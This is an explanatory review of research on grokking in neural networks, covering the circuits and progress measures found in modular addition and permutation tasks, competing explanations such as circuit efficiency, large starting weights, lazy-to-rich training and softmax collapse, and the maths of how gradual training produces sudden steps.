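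Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, after the addition circuit has formed. Before cleanup, the memorised part of the network contributes only noise to the logits for test pairs. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only the key frequencies at earlier checkpoints, which made the network more accurate than it was when intact. The network had therefore partly learned to add before its test accuracy jumped. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised part, which needs larger weights than the addition circuit does.

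### What was gradual and what was not

Excluded loss is the best evidence of gradual change, because it rose over thousands of epochs while training and test loss stayed flat. The strength of each key frequency in the logits also grew fairly smoothly.

Other measurements changed more abruptly. Restricted loss starts to fall before test loss does, but its curve bends when grokking begins. Nanda and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to track how concentrated the embedding and output weights were in a few frequencies. The coefficient changed little at first, then rose sharply during cleanup. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and much faster during cleanup.

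Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from a mechanism that gradually grows stronger, followed by the removal of memorised answers, rather than from a sudden shift. Their measurements support the claim that the mechanism forms gradually. But the removal was fairly quick, and several internal quantities changed sharply at the same time as the behaviour. Tracking only the Gini coefficient, for example, would have given little warning.

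The evidence that the circuit causes the jump comes mainly from ablation, but some comes from changing the training. A network trained without weight decay did not grok, and its excluded loss did not rise. This fits the idea that grokking depends on the circuit forming first, but weight decay affects every weight, so the experiment does not isolate the circuit's effect.

### Limits of these measures

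Nanda and colleagues note that their measures apply to small networks on one arithmetic task and took a lot of manual work to find. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. In all five runs, memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs. The time a network takes to memorise is therefore little help in predicting when it will grok.

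The measures also depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the finished network. These frequencies differ between seeds, so nobody could choose them in advance by studying an earlier run. To avoid this problem, Nanda and colleagues also calculated excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and took the highest value, with broadly similar results. This version could be used during training, but only by someone who already knew that the network would solve the task with waves.

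Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider the Fourier-based measures too complicated. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, they propose instead using the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers. This is easier to calculate, but still requires knowing how the inputs are ordered.

Even small networks can improve suddenly without memorisation followed by cleanup. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step. Sums almost never repeated, so memorising answers would not have helped, and the training and test losses fell together. The network still learned the digits of the answer in separate, abrupt steps. When they limited the training data to 700 examples, the network memorised them first and then grokked. Limited data therefore explains the gap between training and test performance, but something else must explain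 why the network learned each digit abruptly.

Large language models differ even more from the networks in these experiments because they train on far more data, repeat it much less and use different amounts of weight decay. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that the numerical results from grokking experiments apply to training large language models.

### The clock and the pizza

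Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some similar networks learn modular addition with a different algorithm. Their paper, *The Clock and the Pizza*, compares this algorithm with the one described above, which they call the clock.

The alternative, called the pizza, also starts by placing the numbers on a circle. The network then takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line gives the answer. The areas nearest to these lines are shaped like slices of pizza. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, whereas the pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which MLP neurons can easily produce.

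At each frequency, the pizza gives a possible answer $c$ a score of about

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first makes the score depend on how far apart the two inputs are. If the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross, and the network cannot identify the right answer. On a 12-hour clock, this happens for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, although their sums are different.

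Modulo 7, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 3 for both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6. The pizza also gives it 3 for 1 + 1, where the two inputs are the same, but only 1.75 for 3 + 6, which is still higher than the best wrong answer's 0.22. Using several frequencies compensates for this weakness, because two inputs on opposite sides of one circle are usually closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on distance to tell the two algorithms apart. They trained two types of network to add modulo 59, a standard transformer and one with its attention fixed to treat all positions equally. In the network with fixed attention, the score (logit) of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, while the clock formula explained about 75%.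 Its accuracy fell to 33% with one circle and was 91% with three. The standard transformer behaved like the clock algorithm and got every answer right with three circles.

They then trained many networks with attention strengths between these two extremes. Most learned the pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the clock algorithm when it was strong, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. In wider networks, the boundary was at a higher attention strength. All of the networks in this comparison reached 100% test accuracy, so accuracy could not be used to tell which algorithm a network had learned.

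Some networks used neither algorithm. Of the single-layer transformers that reached perfect test accuracy on modular addition, only 34% had embeddings that formed clean circles. With two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others had embeddings that formed a line or a more complicated curve. The networks varied widely in the strength of their attention, and the definition of a circle was strict, so these figures do not measure how common the clock is in standard transformers.

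Restricted loss, one of the progress measures, keeps only the waves that depend on $a+b$. The pizza's extra factor averages about 0.64 over all pairs of inputs, so keeping only those waves would turn the pizza's logits into a weaker version of the clock's. Restricted loss should therefore fall as either algorithm forms, and researchers cannot tell from a fall which one is forming. If a network does not use a small set of frequencies, there are no key frequencies to keep or remove, and researchers would need a different measure.

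### Networks that combine permutations

The same question arises for harder operations. In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to get an element of the set, subject to a few conditions. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects, called permutations, form another. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and the order can affect the result.

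Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argue that the addition algorithm is a special case of a method that works for any finite group. The method assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency corresponds to a different representation. To combine $a$ and $b$, the network would look up their matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them, and score each possible answer $c$ by

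$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$, and the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct answer. For rotations, it equals $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is the addition network's score multiplied by two.

They tested this on networks with a single hidden layer. In the network they studied most closely, two representations accounted for 85% of the variation in the logits. One records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other uses four-by-four matrices. Removing what the algorithm predicted for both representations raised the loss from almost zero to 7.60, which is worse than random guessing.

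Chughtai and colleagues then calculated restricted and excluded loss for this network, using the two representations instead of key frequencies. They found the same three phases, and the network again grokked during cleanup, after restricted loss had started to fall. This is evidence that the approach works for more than modular addition.

But they also report that each representation appeared suddenly in the embedding and output weights. The even-or-odd representation appeared around epoch 250 and the larger one around epoch 50,000. In another run, the network grokked in two stages because it learned different representations at different times. Across 50 seeds, the networks varied in how many representations they learned and which ones. As with the key frequencies, a measure based on the representations in one finished network might therefore miss what is happening in another.

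### A different explanation of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on permutations of five and six objects, but they argue that its neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets instead of multiplying matrices. For example, all the permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1 form a coset.

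Suppose a neuron detects whether two permutations, applied in turn, move an object from place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves the object to some intermediate place, and the second must move it from there to place 1. The neuron has a different value for each possible intermediate place (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4), and it takes the value of the place the first permutation moves the object to. The second permutation moves the contents of one place to place 1, and the neuron adds the negative of that place's value. The sum is zero exactly when the two places match. With five objects, there are 25 pairs of starting and final places, and knowing which pairs occur is enough to identify the resulting permutation.

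Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and found that nearly all the neurons were organised around cosets. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks.

Stander and colleagues also changed the neurons to take the absolute value instead of turning negative values into zero. Originally, a zero could mean either that the two values cancelled out or that their sum was negative. With the absolute value, the result is zero only when the two values cancel, so the change should help if the coset explanation is right. The loss did fall, and accuracy was 100%. They say the matrix explanation does not predict this.

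They could not reproduce two important parts of the evidence for matrix multiplication. Apart from the even-or-odd representation, they found no sign that the embeddings store the matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them. They did find the logit pattern that Chughtai and colleagues reported, but they proved that counting shared cosets can also produce it. Power and colleagues had published a related clue in 2022, a plot of a network trained on permutations with clusters that matched cosets.

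If Stander and colleagues are right, restricted loss could still work as a progress measure for these networks. Sorting permutations by coset also concentrates the activations in particular representations, so keeping those representations would preserve the coset circuit. A progress measure can therefore isolate the important part of a network's output even if researchers are wrong about how the network calculates it. This makes the measure more robust, but it also means that its success is weak evidence for the algorithm that inspired it.

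The coset explanation also suggests another way to measure progress. Let $f$ be the value a neuron assigns to each permutation. For a given way of dividing the permutations into cosets, Stander and colleagues calculate

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{cosets}} \operatorname{Var}(f \text{ within the coset})}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

$C$ is zero if a neuron gives every permutation in a coset the same value. In one training run, the median $C$ across neurons fell rapidly from about 1 to almost zero as test loss approached its final low level. For one neuron in another run, $C$ fell from 2.96 to less than 0.00001 between steps 100,000 and 130,000.

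Measured by $C$, the inside of the network seems to change about as abruptly as its behaviour, but $C$ can change sharply even if a rough version of the solution has been forming for some time. Like the Gini coefficient in the addition network, $C$ measures how cleanly the network implements its solution. At step 100,000, that neuron already responded strongly to one of its cosets, and the later steps mostly made its values within the other cosets more uniform.

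## Why does a network memorise first and generalise later?

The measurements in the addition network show a circuit forming over thousands of epochs, but they do not explain why the network memorised first, or why it kept changing after it got every training example right. Most proposed explanations involve the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

### Circuit efficiency

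Cross-entropy loss can keep falling after a network has learned to answer every training example correctly. If the network doubles all its logits, its answers stay the same, but it becomes more confident in them and the loss goes down. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total that training reduces as

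$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the weight norm and $\alpha$ is the strength of the weight decay.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Suppose a network can fit its training data with either a memorising circuit or a generalising one. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other. If the generalising circuit also takes longer to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

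Varma and colleagues used a simulation to check that these conditions are sufficient, replacing real circuits with two lookup tables of adjustable strength. When the conditions held, test loss fell long after training loss, as in grokking. Test loss never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and it fell without delay when both tables could be learned equally fast.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, while a generalising circuit already gives the right answer to it. As an invented illustration, suppose that reaching a certain logit takes a squared weight norm of 1 per example by memorising and 1,000 in total by generalising:

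| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of generalising | Weight decay favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | Memorising |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | Generalising |

Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. Using addition modulo 113, they separately tested the weight norm needed for memorising and for generalising. As the training set grew, networks trained on random answers, which can only memorise, needed a larger weight norm to reach the same logits. Networks that relied almost entirely on the addition algorithm needed about the same norm at every training set size, although the norm varied a lot between seeds.

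### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a much smaller dataset, memorising again becomes more efficient than generalising, so the network should lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table and then continued with only part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though the networks had seen no new examples.

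The drop came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. This was also predicted, because changing the strength does not change which circuit is more efficient. Ungrokking also occurred on other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks.

Near the critical dataset size, a network might end up using both circuits. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six networks ended with intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83%. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. It supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed semi-grokking but did not require it.

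The critical size varies. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70% test accuracy, but networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800–1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified because the result depends on which circuits training finds. The length of training probably matters too. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at about 39–42% of the addition table in runs of 40,000 steps, while some of Varma and colleagues' much longer runs generalised fully with 16% or less.

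If circuit efficiency is the right explanation, the generalising circuit's share of the logits should grow gradually. In one run, its contribution to the correct answer overtook the memorising circuit's by about step 1,500, but test loss did not begin to fall until around step 3,500. The method tends to overestimate the generalising circuit's contribution, so the actual delay may have been shorter.

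The theory's main weakness is that it relies on weight decay, and some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that even without weight decay, training favours efficient circuits, though less strongly. They leave open why the generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

### Starting weights that are too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the weight norm at which training starts. They trained networks at many different weight norms, holding the norm fixed during each run. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. Test loss was lowest in a middle range and rose on either side.

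A network that starts above this range soon fits its training data. The training loss is then almost flat, so it hardly moves the weights any further. Weight decay slowly shrinks them until the norm reaches the range where the network generalises. If weight decay is the only force acting on the norm, the norm shrinks exponentially, and the time it takes to fall from $w_0$ to the right value $w_c$ is

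$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate of decay. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. Liu and colleagues found this inverse relationship in a transformer learning modular addition, across roughly a hundredfold range of weight decay. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a similar rule for linear models and also finds it in modular addition.

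Liu and colleagues produced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules by starting with unusually large weights and using little training data. They removed it in the transformer by holding the weight norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

Networks trained on modular addition show grokking even with normal-sized starting weights. Liu and colleagues argue that a network needs larger weights to work with disordered embeddings than with orderly ones, so normal-sized starting weights are too large for the final solution.

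The weight norm is the main quantity to watch, and it can be measured without knowing how the network solves its task. Some recent evidence suggests that grokking happens at a fairly consistent critical norm. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), this norm varied by only about 15% across five networks of the same width.

The norm does not always fall. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that the norm controls the length of the delay, but acknowledges several counterexamples to the idea that it is always the cause. Golechha, for instance, found grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising. In another experiment, a sparse part of a network generalised faster than a full network with the same norm.

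### From fixed features to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that does not require the norm to fall. A network's features are the quantities it computes from an input and then combines to produce an answer. In what researchers call lazy training, the weights move so little that these features stay almost fixed. The network's output $f$ for an input $x$ is then approximately

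$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

where $w_0$ stands for the starting weights. This is a linear model in the weights. It can often fit the training data by combining the random features it started with, but the result may be useless on new examples. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it fits the data lazily and only later learns better features.

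In the simplest example, the correct answer is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. The network's neurons respond to their inputs almost linearly, with only a small squared term. At first, training adjusts the linear part to fit the training examples, and test loss rises. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights begin to line up with the hidden direction and test loss falls. The weight norm increased during training, which used plain gradient descent with no weight decay. It also increased in a small network that grokked addition modulo 23 without weight decay.

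To test the explanation, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data, so the features barely change. When the constant is small, the weights have to move further and the features change early. Changing only this constant removed the delay in the modular addition transformer and in Liu and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. Kumar and colleagues conclude that large starting weights cause grokking because they make training lazy.

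The match between the network's features and the correct answers should improve gradually. This match is measured by checking whether inputs that the network treats as similar also have similar answers. In the squared-component example, the mismatch is one of three terms that add up to the test loss, so tracking it may give little warning beyond the test loss. The theory also does not predict how long the change from lazy to rich training will take.

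### Rounding errors that stop learning

Kumar and colleagues' examples without weight decay were small networks trained to reduce squared error. Deeper networks and networks trained with cross-entropy usually do need weight decay to grok. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace this to a rounding error in the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities:

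$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of answer $c$, and the sum is over all possible answers. Suppose the correct answer modulo 113 has a logit 25 higher than each of the 112 wrong answers. If the correct answer's term is scaled to 1, the wrong answers' terms add up to $112\,e^{-25}$, or about 0.0000000016. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so it rounds the total of 1.0000000016 to 1. The loss on that example becomes exactly zero, and so does the correction to the correct answer's logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. When they set those corrections to zero artificially, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

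Logits grow large because scaling them up is an easy way to reduce the loss once training accuracy is perfect. Scaling makes the network more confident without changing any of its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that, after training accuracy became perfect, training mostly pushed the weights further in the direction they already had. In the output layers, the similarity between the direction of this push and the direction of the weights reached 0.9, where 1 would mean they were identical.

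They tried two ways of preventing the rounding errors. Using 64-bit numbers postponed the collapse and let networks generalise further before they stopped. They also replaced $e^x$ in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

With this version, called StableMax, networks grokked without weight decay in cases where they had previously never generalised, and their weight norms rose substantially as they did so. These fixes made late generalisation possible but did not remove the delay.

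A third change did remove it. If $g$ is the gradient, which training uses to correct the weights, Prieto and colleagues subtracted the part that lies along the existing weights:

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{w\cdot g}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

With this method, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay and without memorising first. This is strong evidence that scaling up the logits causes much of the delay on these tasks.

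It also suggests that weight decay helps because it pulls the weights back along the same direction. Squared error also limits the growth, because logits that overshoot their target raise the error. That would explain why Kumar and colleagues' small networks could grok without weight decay. Squared error is not always enough, though, since networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same setting.

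Rounding may also cause some of the instabilities that seemed to take the place of weight decay in earlier grokking experiments. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) attributes one well-known kind of sudden loss spike to the same calculation, and the spikes disappeared when the loss was computed with 64-bit numbers. Prieto and colleagues suggest that such spikes can let a network grok by preventing a complete collapse.

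In this explanation, the gradual changes are in the size of the logits and the share of training examples whose loss has been rounded to zero. Both track an obstacle to learning, so they can show that a network is about to stop learning, but not how close it is to generalising.

Grokking experiments usually give each number its own symbol, which makes individual pairs easy to memorise. When Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random 14-digit binary code, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

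### Representations that improve before accuracy does

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) study the network's last layer (the readout) separately from everything before it (the encoder). They suggest that the readout adapts to the training examples faster than the encoder learns representations that work on new examples.

One way to measure the encoder's progress is to group its activations by correct answer and project them onto a small number of random dimensions. The measure is the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. The better the encoder distinguishes the answers, the lower this number is. Calculating it requires the correct answers but no knowledge of the network's algorithm.

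In experiments with standard MLP networks and transformers on modular addition, permutations and the hidden-bits task, the measure had already made 20–80% of its total improvement on training examples, and 5–50% on test examples, before test accuracy began to rise. At the extremes, the encoder had made half of its improvement on test examples while test accuracy was still flat, or nearly all of that improvement came during or after grokking.

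During the same period, the encoder's features were much better suited to training the readout on the training examples than on the test examples. This gap was typically largest after the network reached perfect training accuracy but before grokking began, and then it shrank. It was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok.

Chou and colleagues present these results as evidence against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich explanation, in which features stay fixed until grokking begins. But Kumar and colleagues could vary the delay continuously, which fits well with features that change slowly from the start. The new results mainly correct the idea that training switches abruptly from one kind to another.

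Unusual starting weights and a reduced training set are a more serious problem for one of the *Omnigrok* experiments, which uses handwritten digits. Chou and colleagues repeated it and regularly fitted a new readout to the encoder. The new readouts got worse before test accuracy rose, which means that the encoder was deteriorating. An encoder can therefore get worse, as well as better, during a long plateau in test accuracy. Both the deterioration and the delay in generalising disappeared with ordinary starting weights and the full training set.

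### Grokking without a neural network

Some much simpler systems also grok, which helps show what grokking requires. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear model to copy another linear model, and counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a chosen threshold.

Training and test loss both fell smoothly, but test loss was higher and so took longer to reach the level needed for high accuracy. If $\lambda$ is the number of input values divided by the number of training examples, and is below 1, then late in training

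$$L_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{L_{\text{train}}}{(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}.$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.9, for example, test loss is about 380 times as high as training loss. The delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy is approximately

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\sqrt{\lambda})\big)}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. With 1,000 input values and a learning rate of 0.01, this comes to about 700 steps for 2,000 training examples and about 56,000 steps for 1,111.

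Levi and colleagues study a model that groks without weight decay, even though it has no features to learn and no softmax. Its test loss falls gradually, and nothing special happens inside the model when that loss crosses the threshold used to define accuracy. They therefore call this kind of grokking an artefact of how accuracy is defined. This cannot fully explain grokking in modular addition, where test loss itself stays high for a long time before it falls.

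Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found a case closer to modular addition. They used a kernel machine, which predicts by measuring how similar a new input is to each training example. Kernel machines normally cannot learn features, so after fitting the training data, the researchers calculated which combinations of input values affected the predictions most, rescaled the inputs to emphasise those combinations, and fitted the data again.

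On arithmetic modulo 61, the machine fitted the training data perfectly in every round. For about eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly changed, even when computed only on the output for the correct answer. Test accuracy then rose to 100% within a few rounds.

The matrix that rescaled the inputs had been changing gradually all along. Its entries formed an increasingly regular pattern of diagonal stripes, and two measures of this pattern improved almost linearly at first. When Mallinar and colleagues supplied the pattern in advance, ordinary kernel machines learned modular arithmetic easily and neural networks learned it much faster, so the pattern is causally important. As with the addition circuit, though, anyone using these measures as a warning would need to know already that stripes matter, or have a finished model for comparison.

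Mallinar and colleagues' procedure uses no gradient descent, weight decay or softmax, so none of these is necessary for grokking. Their results best fit the idea that grokking depends on slowly learned features. Weight decay and rounding errors may still matter in neural networks.

### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines two of them mathematically. In its account, training first moves quickly to a lazy solution that fits the data, then slowly towards a solution with a smaller norm and learned features. The norm falls and the features change as part of the same slow process. Softmax collapse can interrupt this process, and circuit efficiency explains why weight decay favours the generalising solution at the end.

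These explanations conflict only when someone presents one of them as the cause of all grokking. The evidence rules out both a falling weight norm and weight decay as universal causes. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model that can generalise late without weight decay, although regularisation (weight decay or a similar constraint) affects whether it can reach a given level of test performance.

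Weight decay is not enough either. Gu and colleagues argue that it spreads the number embeddings evenly, but that the network also needs training examples close enough to the test examples. They could limit a network's test accuracy by choosing which pairs it trained on.

None of the explanations clearly covers anti-grokking, which *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports in networks trained without weight decay. These networks generalised and then, after about ten million steps, lost that ability, although their training data had not changed. Ungrokking cannot explain this, because it requires weight decay and a smaller dataset.

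A falling weight norm would have helped predict grokking in Liu and colleagues' transformer, but not in Kumar and colleagues' networks, where the norm rose as the networks learned to generalise.

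## How can gradual training produce a sudden step, and is the step a phase transition?

Training makes many small changes to the weights, and the loss varies smoothly with them. Performance can still stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply, without a jump in either the weights or the loss. The reason is easiest to see in a network with only two weights.

### A skill that depends on two layers

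Suppose a network has to copy a number from its input to its output. The number passes through one weight, $a$, and then through another, $b$, so the output is $ab$ times the input. The product $s = ab$ measures how much of the skill the network has, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect copying). Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a product grows. If the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$ and the corrections are small, the weights change at the rates

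$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab),$$

where $t$ is training time in units set by the learning rate. Each weight's correction is proportional to the other weight. While both are close to zero, the corrections are tiny, even though the error is at its largest. If the two weights start out equal, the product grows at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = a\frac{db}{dt} + b\frac{da}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(1-s) = 2s(1-s).$$

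Starting from $s = 0.001$, this gives:

| Time | Skill $s$ | $\ln s$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.007 | −4.9 | 0.493 |
| 2 | 0.052 | −3.0 | 0.449 |
| 3 | 0.288 | −1.2 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0.749 | −0.3 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.957 | −0.04 | 0.001 |

The loss falls by 10% of its starting value in the first two units of time, and by more than 80% of that value in the next two. The skill reaches 10% at time 2.4, 50% at 3.5 and 90% at 4.6.

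If $s$ starts at a millionth instead, it reaches half at time 6.9, so the wait doubles. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2 units. Smaller starting weights therefore make the step look sharper on a graph of the whole run, but the rise is no faster.

The third column of the table matters most for hidden progress. Whether the internal change counts as gradual depends on the scale. On a linear scale, $s$ has the same plateau and step as the loss, so it would be a poor progress measure. On a logarithmic scale, $s$ starts rising at once and climbs at an almost constant rate until the skill is largely learned.

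The plateau comes from having two layers. A network with a single weight $w$ could copy the number just as well, but its weight would grow at the rate $1-w$, which is fastest at the start. Starting near zero, the weight would reach 10% of its final value at time 0.1, 50% at 0.7 and 90% at 2.3.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) extended this to networks that learn several things at once. In one example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The difference between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the difference between birds and fish. If a distinction has strength $S$, and $s$ is how much of that strength the network has learned, then $s$ grows at the rate $2s(S-s)$, and learning the distinction takes time roughly proportional to $1/S$. The network therefore learns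 the broad distinction first and the finer ones later, with a plateau between them if their strengths differ enough.

The network's predictions about individual facts can get worse during training. Its prediction that a salmon can fly rises while it is learning what animals have in common, then falls once it learns to tell birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues proved that this temporary rise never happens in a single-layer network.

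These formulas are exact only for linear networks with uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with each other. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely, as did a nonlinear network on the same task. They expected the match for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

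### Why hidden bits can be found gradually

The sudden step is harder to explain in the hidden-bits task, which asks whether $k$ relevant bits out of $n$ contain an odd or even number of ones. Knowing only some of the relevant bits does not help predict the answer, so it is not obvious what progress training could be making during the plateau.

Barak and colleagues found the signal in how a neuron responds to many bits at once. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the answer is the product of the $k$ relevant bits. Suppose a neuron gives every bit the same weight and is active when at least half the bits are +1. The correction to its weight on bit $x_i$ depends on the average of the answer times $x_i$ over the inputs that activate it. If $x_i$ is relevant, it is already in the answer, so multiplying by it again cancels it and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. If $x_i$ is irrelevant, the result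 is a product of $k+1$ bits. The neuron's activity is more strongly correlated with the shorter product.

When two of the five bits matter, the average over all 32 inputs is 0.1875 for each relevant bit and −0.0625 for each of the others. The first correction therefore raises the two relevant weights and slightly lowers the other three, even though the network's accuracy is still at chance.

This difference shrinks quickly as $n$ and $k$ grow, and with small batches of examples, noise hides it. Recovering the relevant bits from the first correction takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples. A long wait is also partly unavoidable, because any method that learns from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, is known to need at least about $n^k$ such averages. The networks that Barak and colleagues trained came fairly close to this limit on small problems.

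They proved the sharpest result for a specially designed network. It divides the bits into $k$ groups, each containing one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums together. If all the weights start at 1, the $k$ relevant weights grow together at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}.$$

This is the same effect as in the two-layer case, but with $k$ factors instead of two. When $k$ is 3, $w$ reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99. For three or more relevant bits, the error stays at or above 49% for almost all of the training time, and the share of training time left after it drops below 49% shrinks towards zero as the groups get larger.

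The logarithm of $w$ no longer rises steadily in this network. When $k$ is 3, $1/w$ changes at a constant rate instead. The scale on which progress looks even therefore depends on the mechanism, and a researcher who does not know the mechanism would not know which scale to use.

For ordinary two-layer networks, Barak and colleagues proved that training succeeds, but their proof covers only a particular choice of starting weights and batches of around $n^k$ examples. At that batch size, the relevant bits stand out after a single step. The proof shows that the signal exists but does not cover the slow accumulation they saw in small-batch experiments. It also requires $k$ to be even and $n$ to be odd, which excludes their example of 3 relevant bits out of 50.

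In their experiments, the error of wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the $k$th power fell from the start, without a plateau, so the plateau is not a property of the task alone. They also trained repeatedly from the same starting weights with different random examples. The time to success varied little between these runs and much more between different starting weights, which suggests that the starting weights largely determine it.

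### What physicists mean by a phase transition

The curves so far are steep but continuous, and a phase transition in physics requires more than that. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) briefly explains the concept before applying it to neural networks.

A physicist varies a control parameter, such as the volume of a container of water vapour, and watches an order parameter, such as the density. The system is most likely to be in whichever state has the lowest cost, and the cost difference between two states grows with the number of particles. If the states differ by $\delta$ per particle and there are $d$ particles, the odds in favour of the cheaper one are

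$$e^{d\delta} : 1.$$

With a difference of 0.01, the odds are 1.1 to 1 for 10 particles and about 22,000 to 1 for 1,000. If the control parameter shifts the advantage to the other state, the small system remains about equally likely to be in either state, while the large one almost certainly switches. The switch is truly discontinuous only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

In a first-order transition, such as vapour turning to liquid, the order parameter jumps between two values. In a continuous transition, it rises from zero without a jump, but its fluctuations grow without limit near the critical point.

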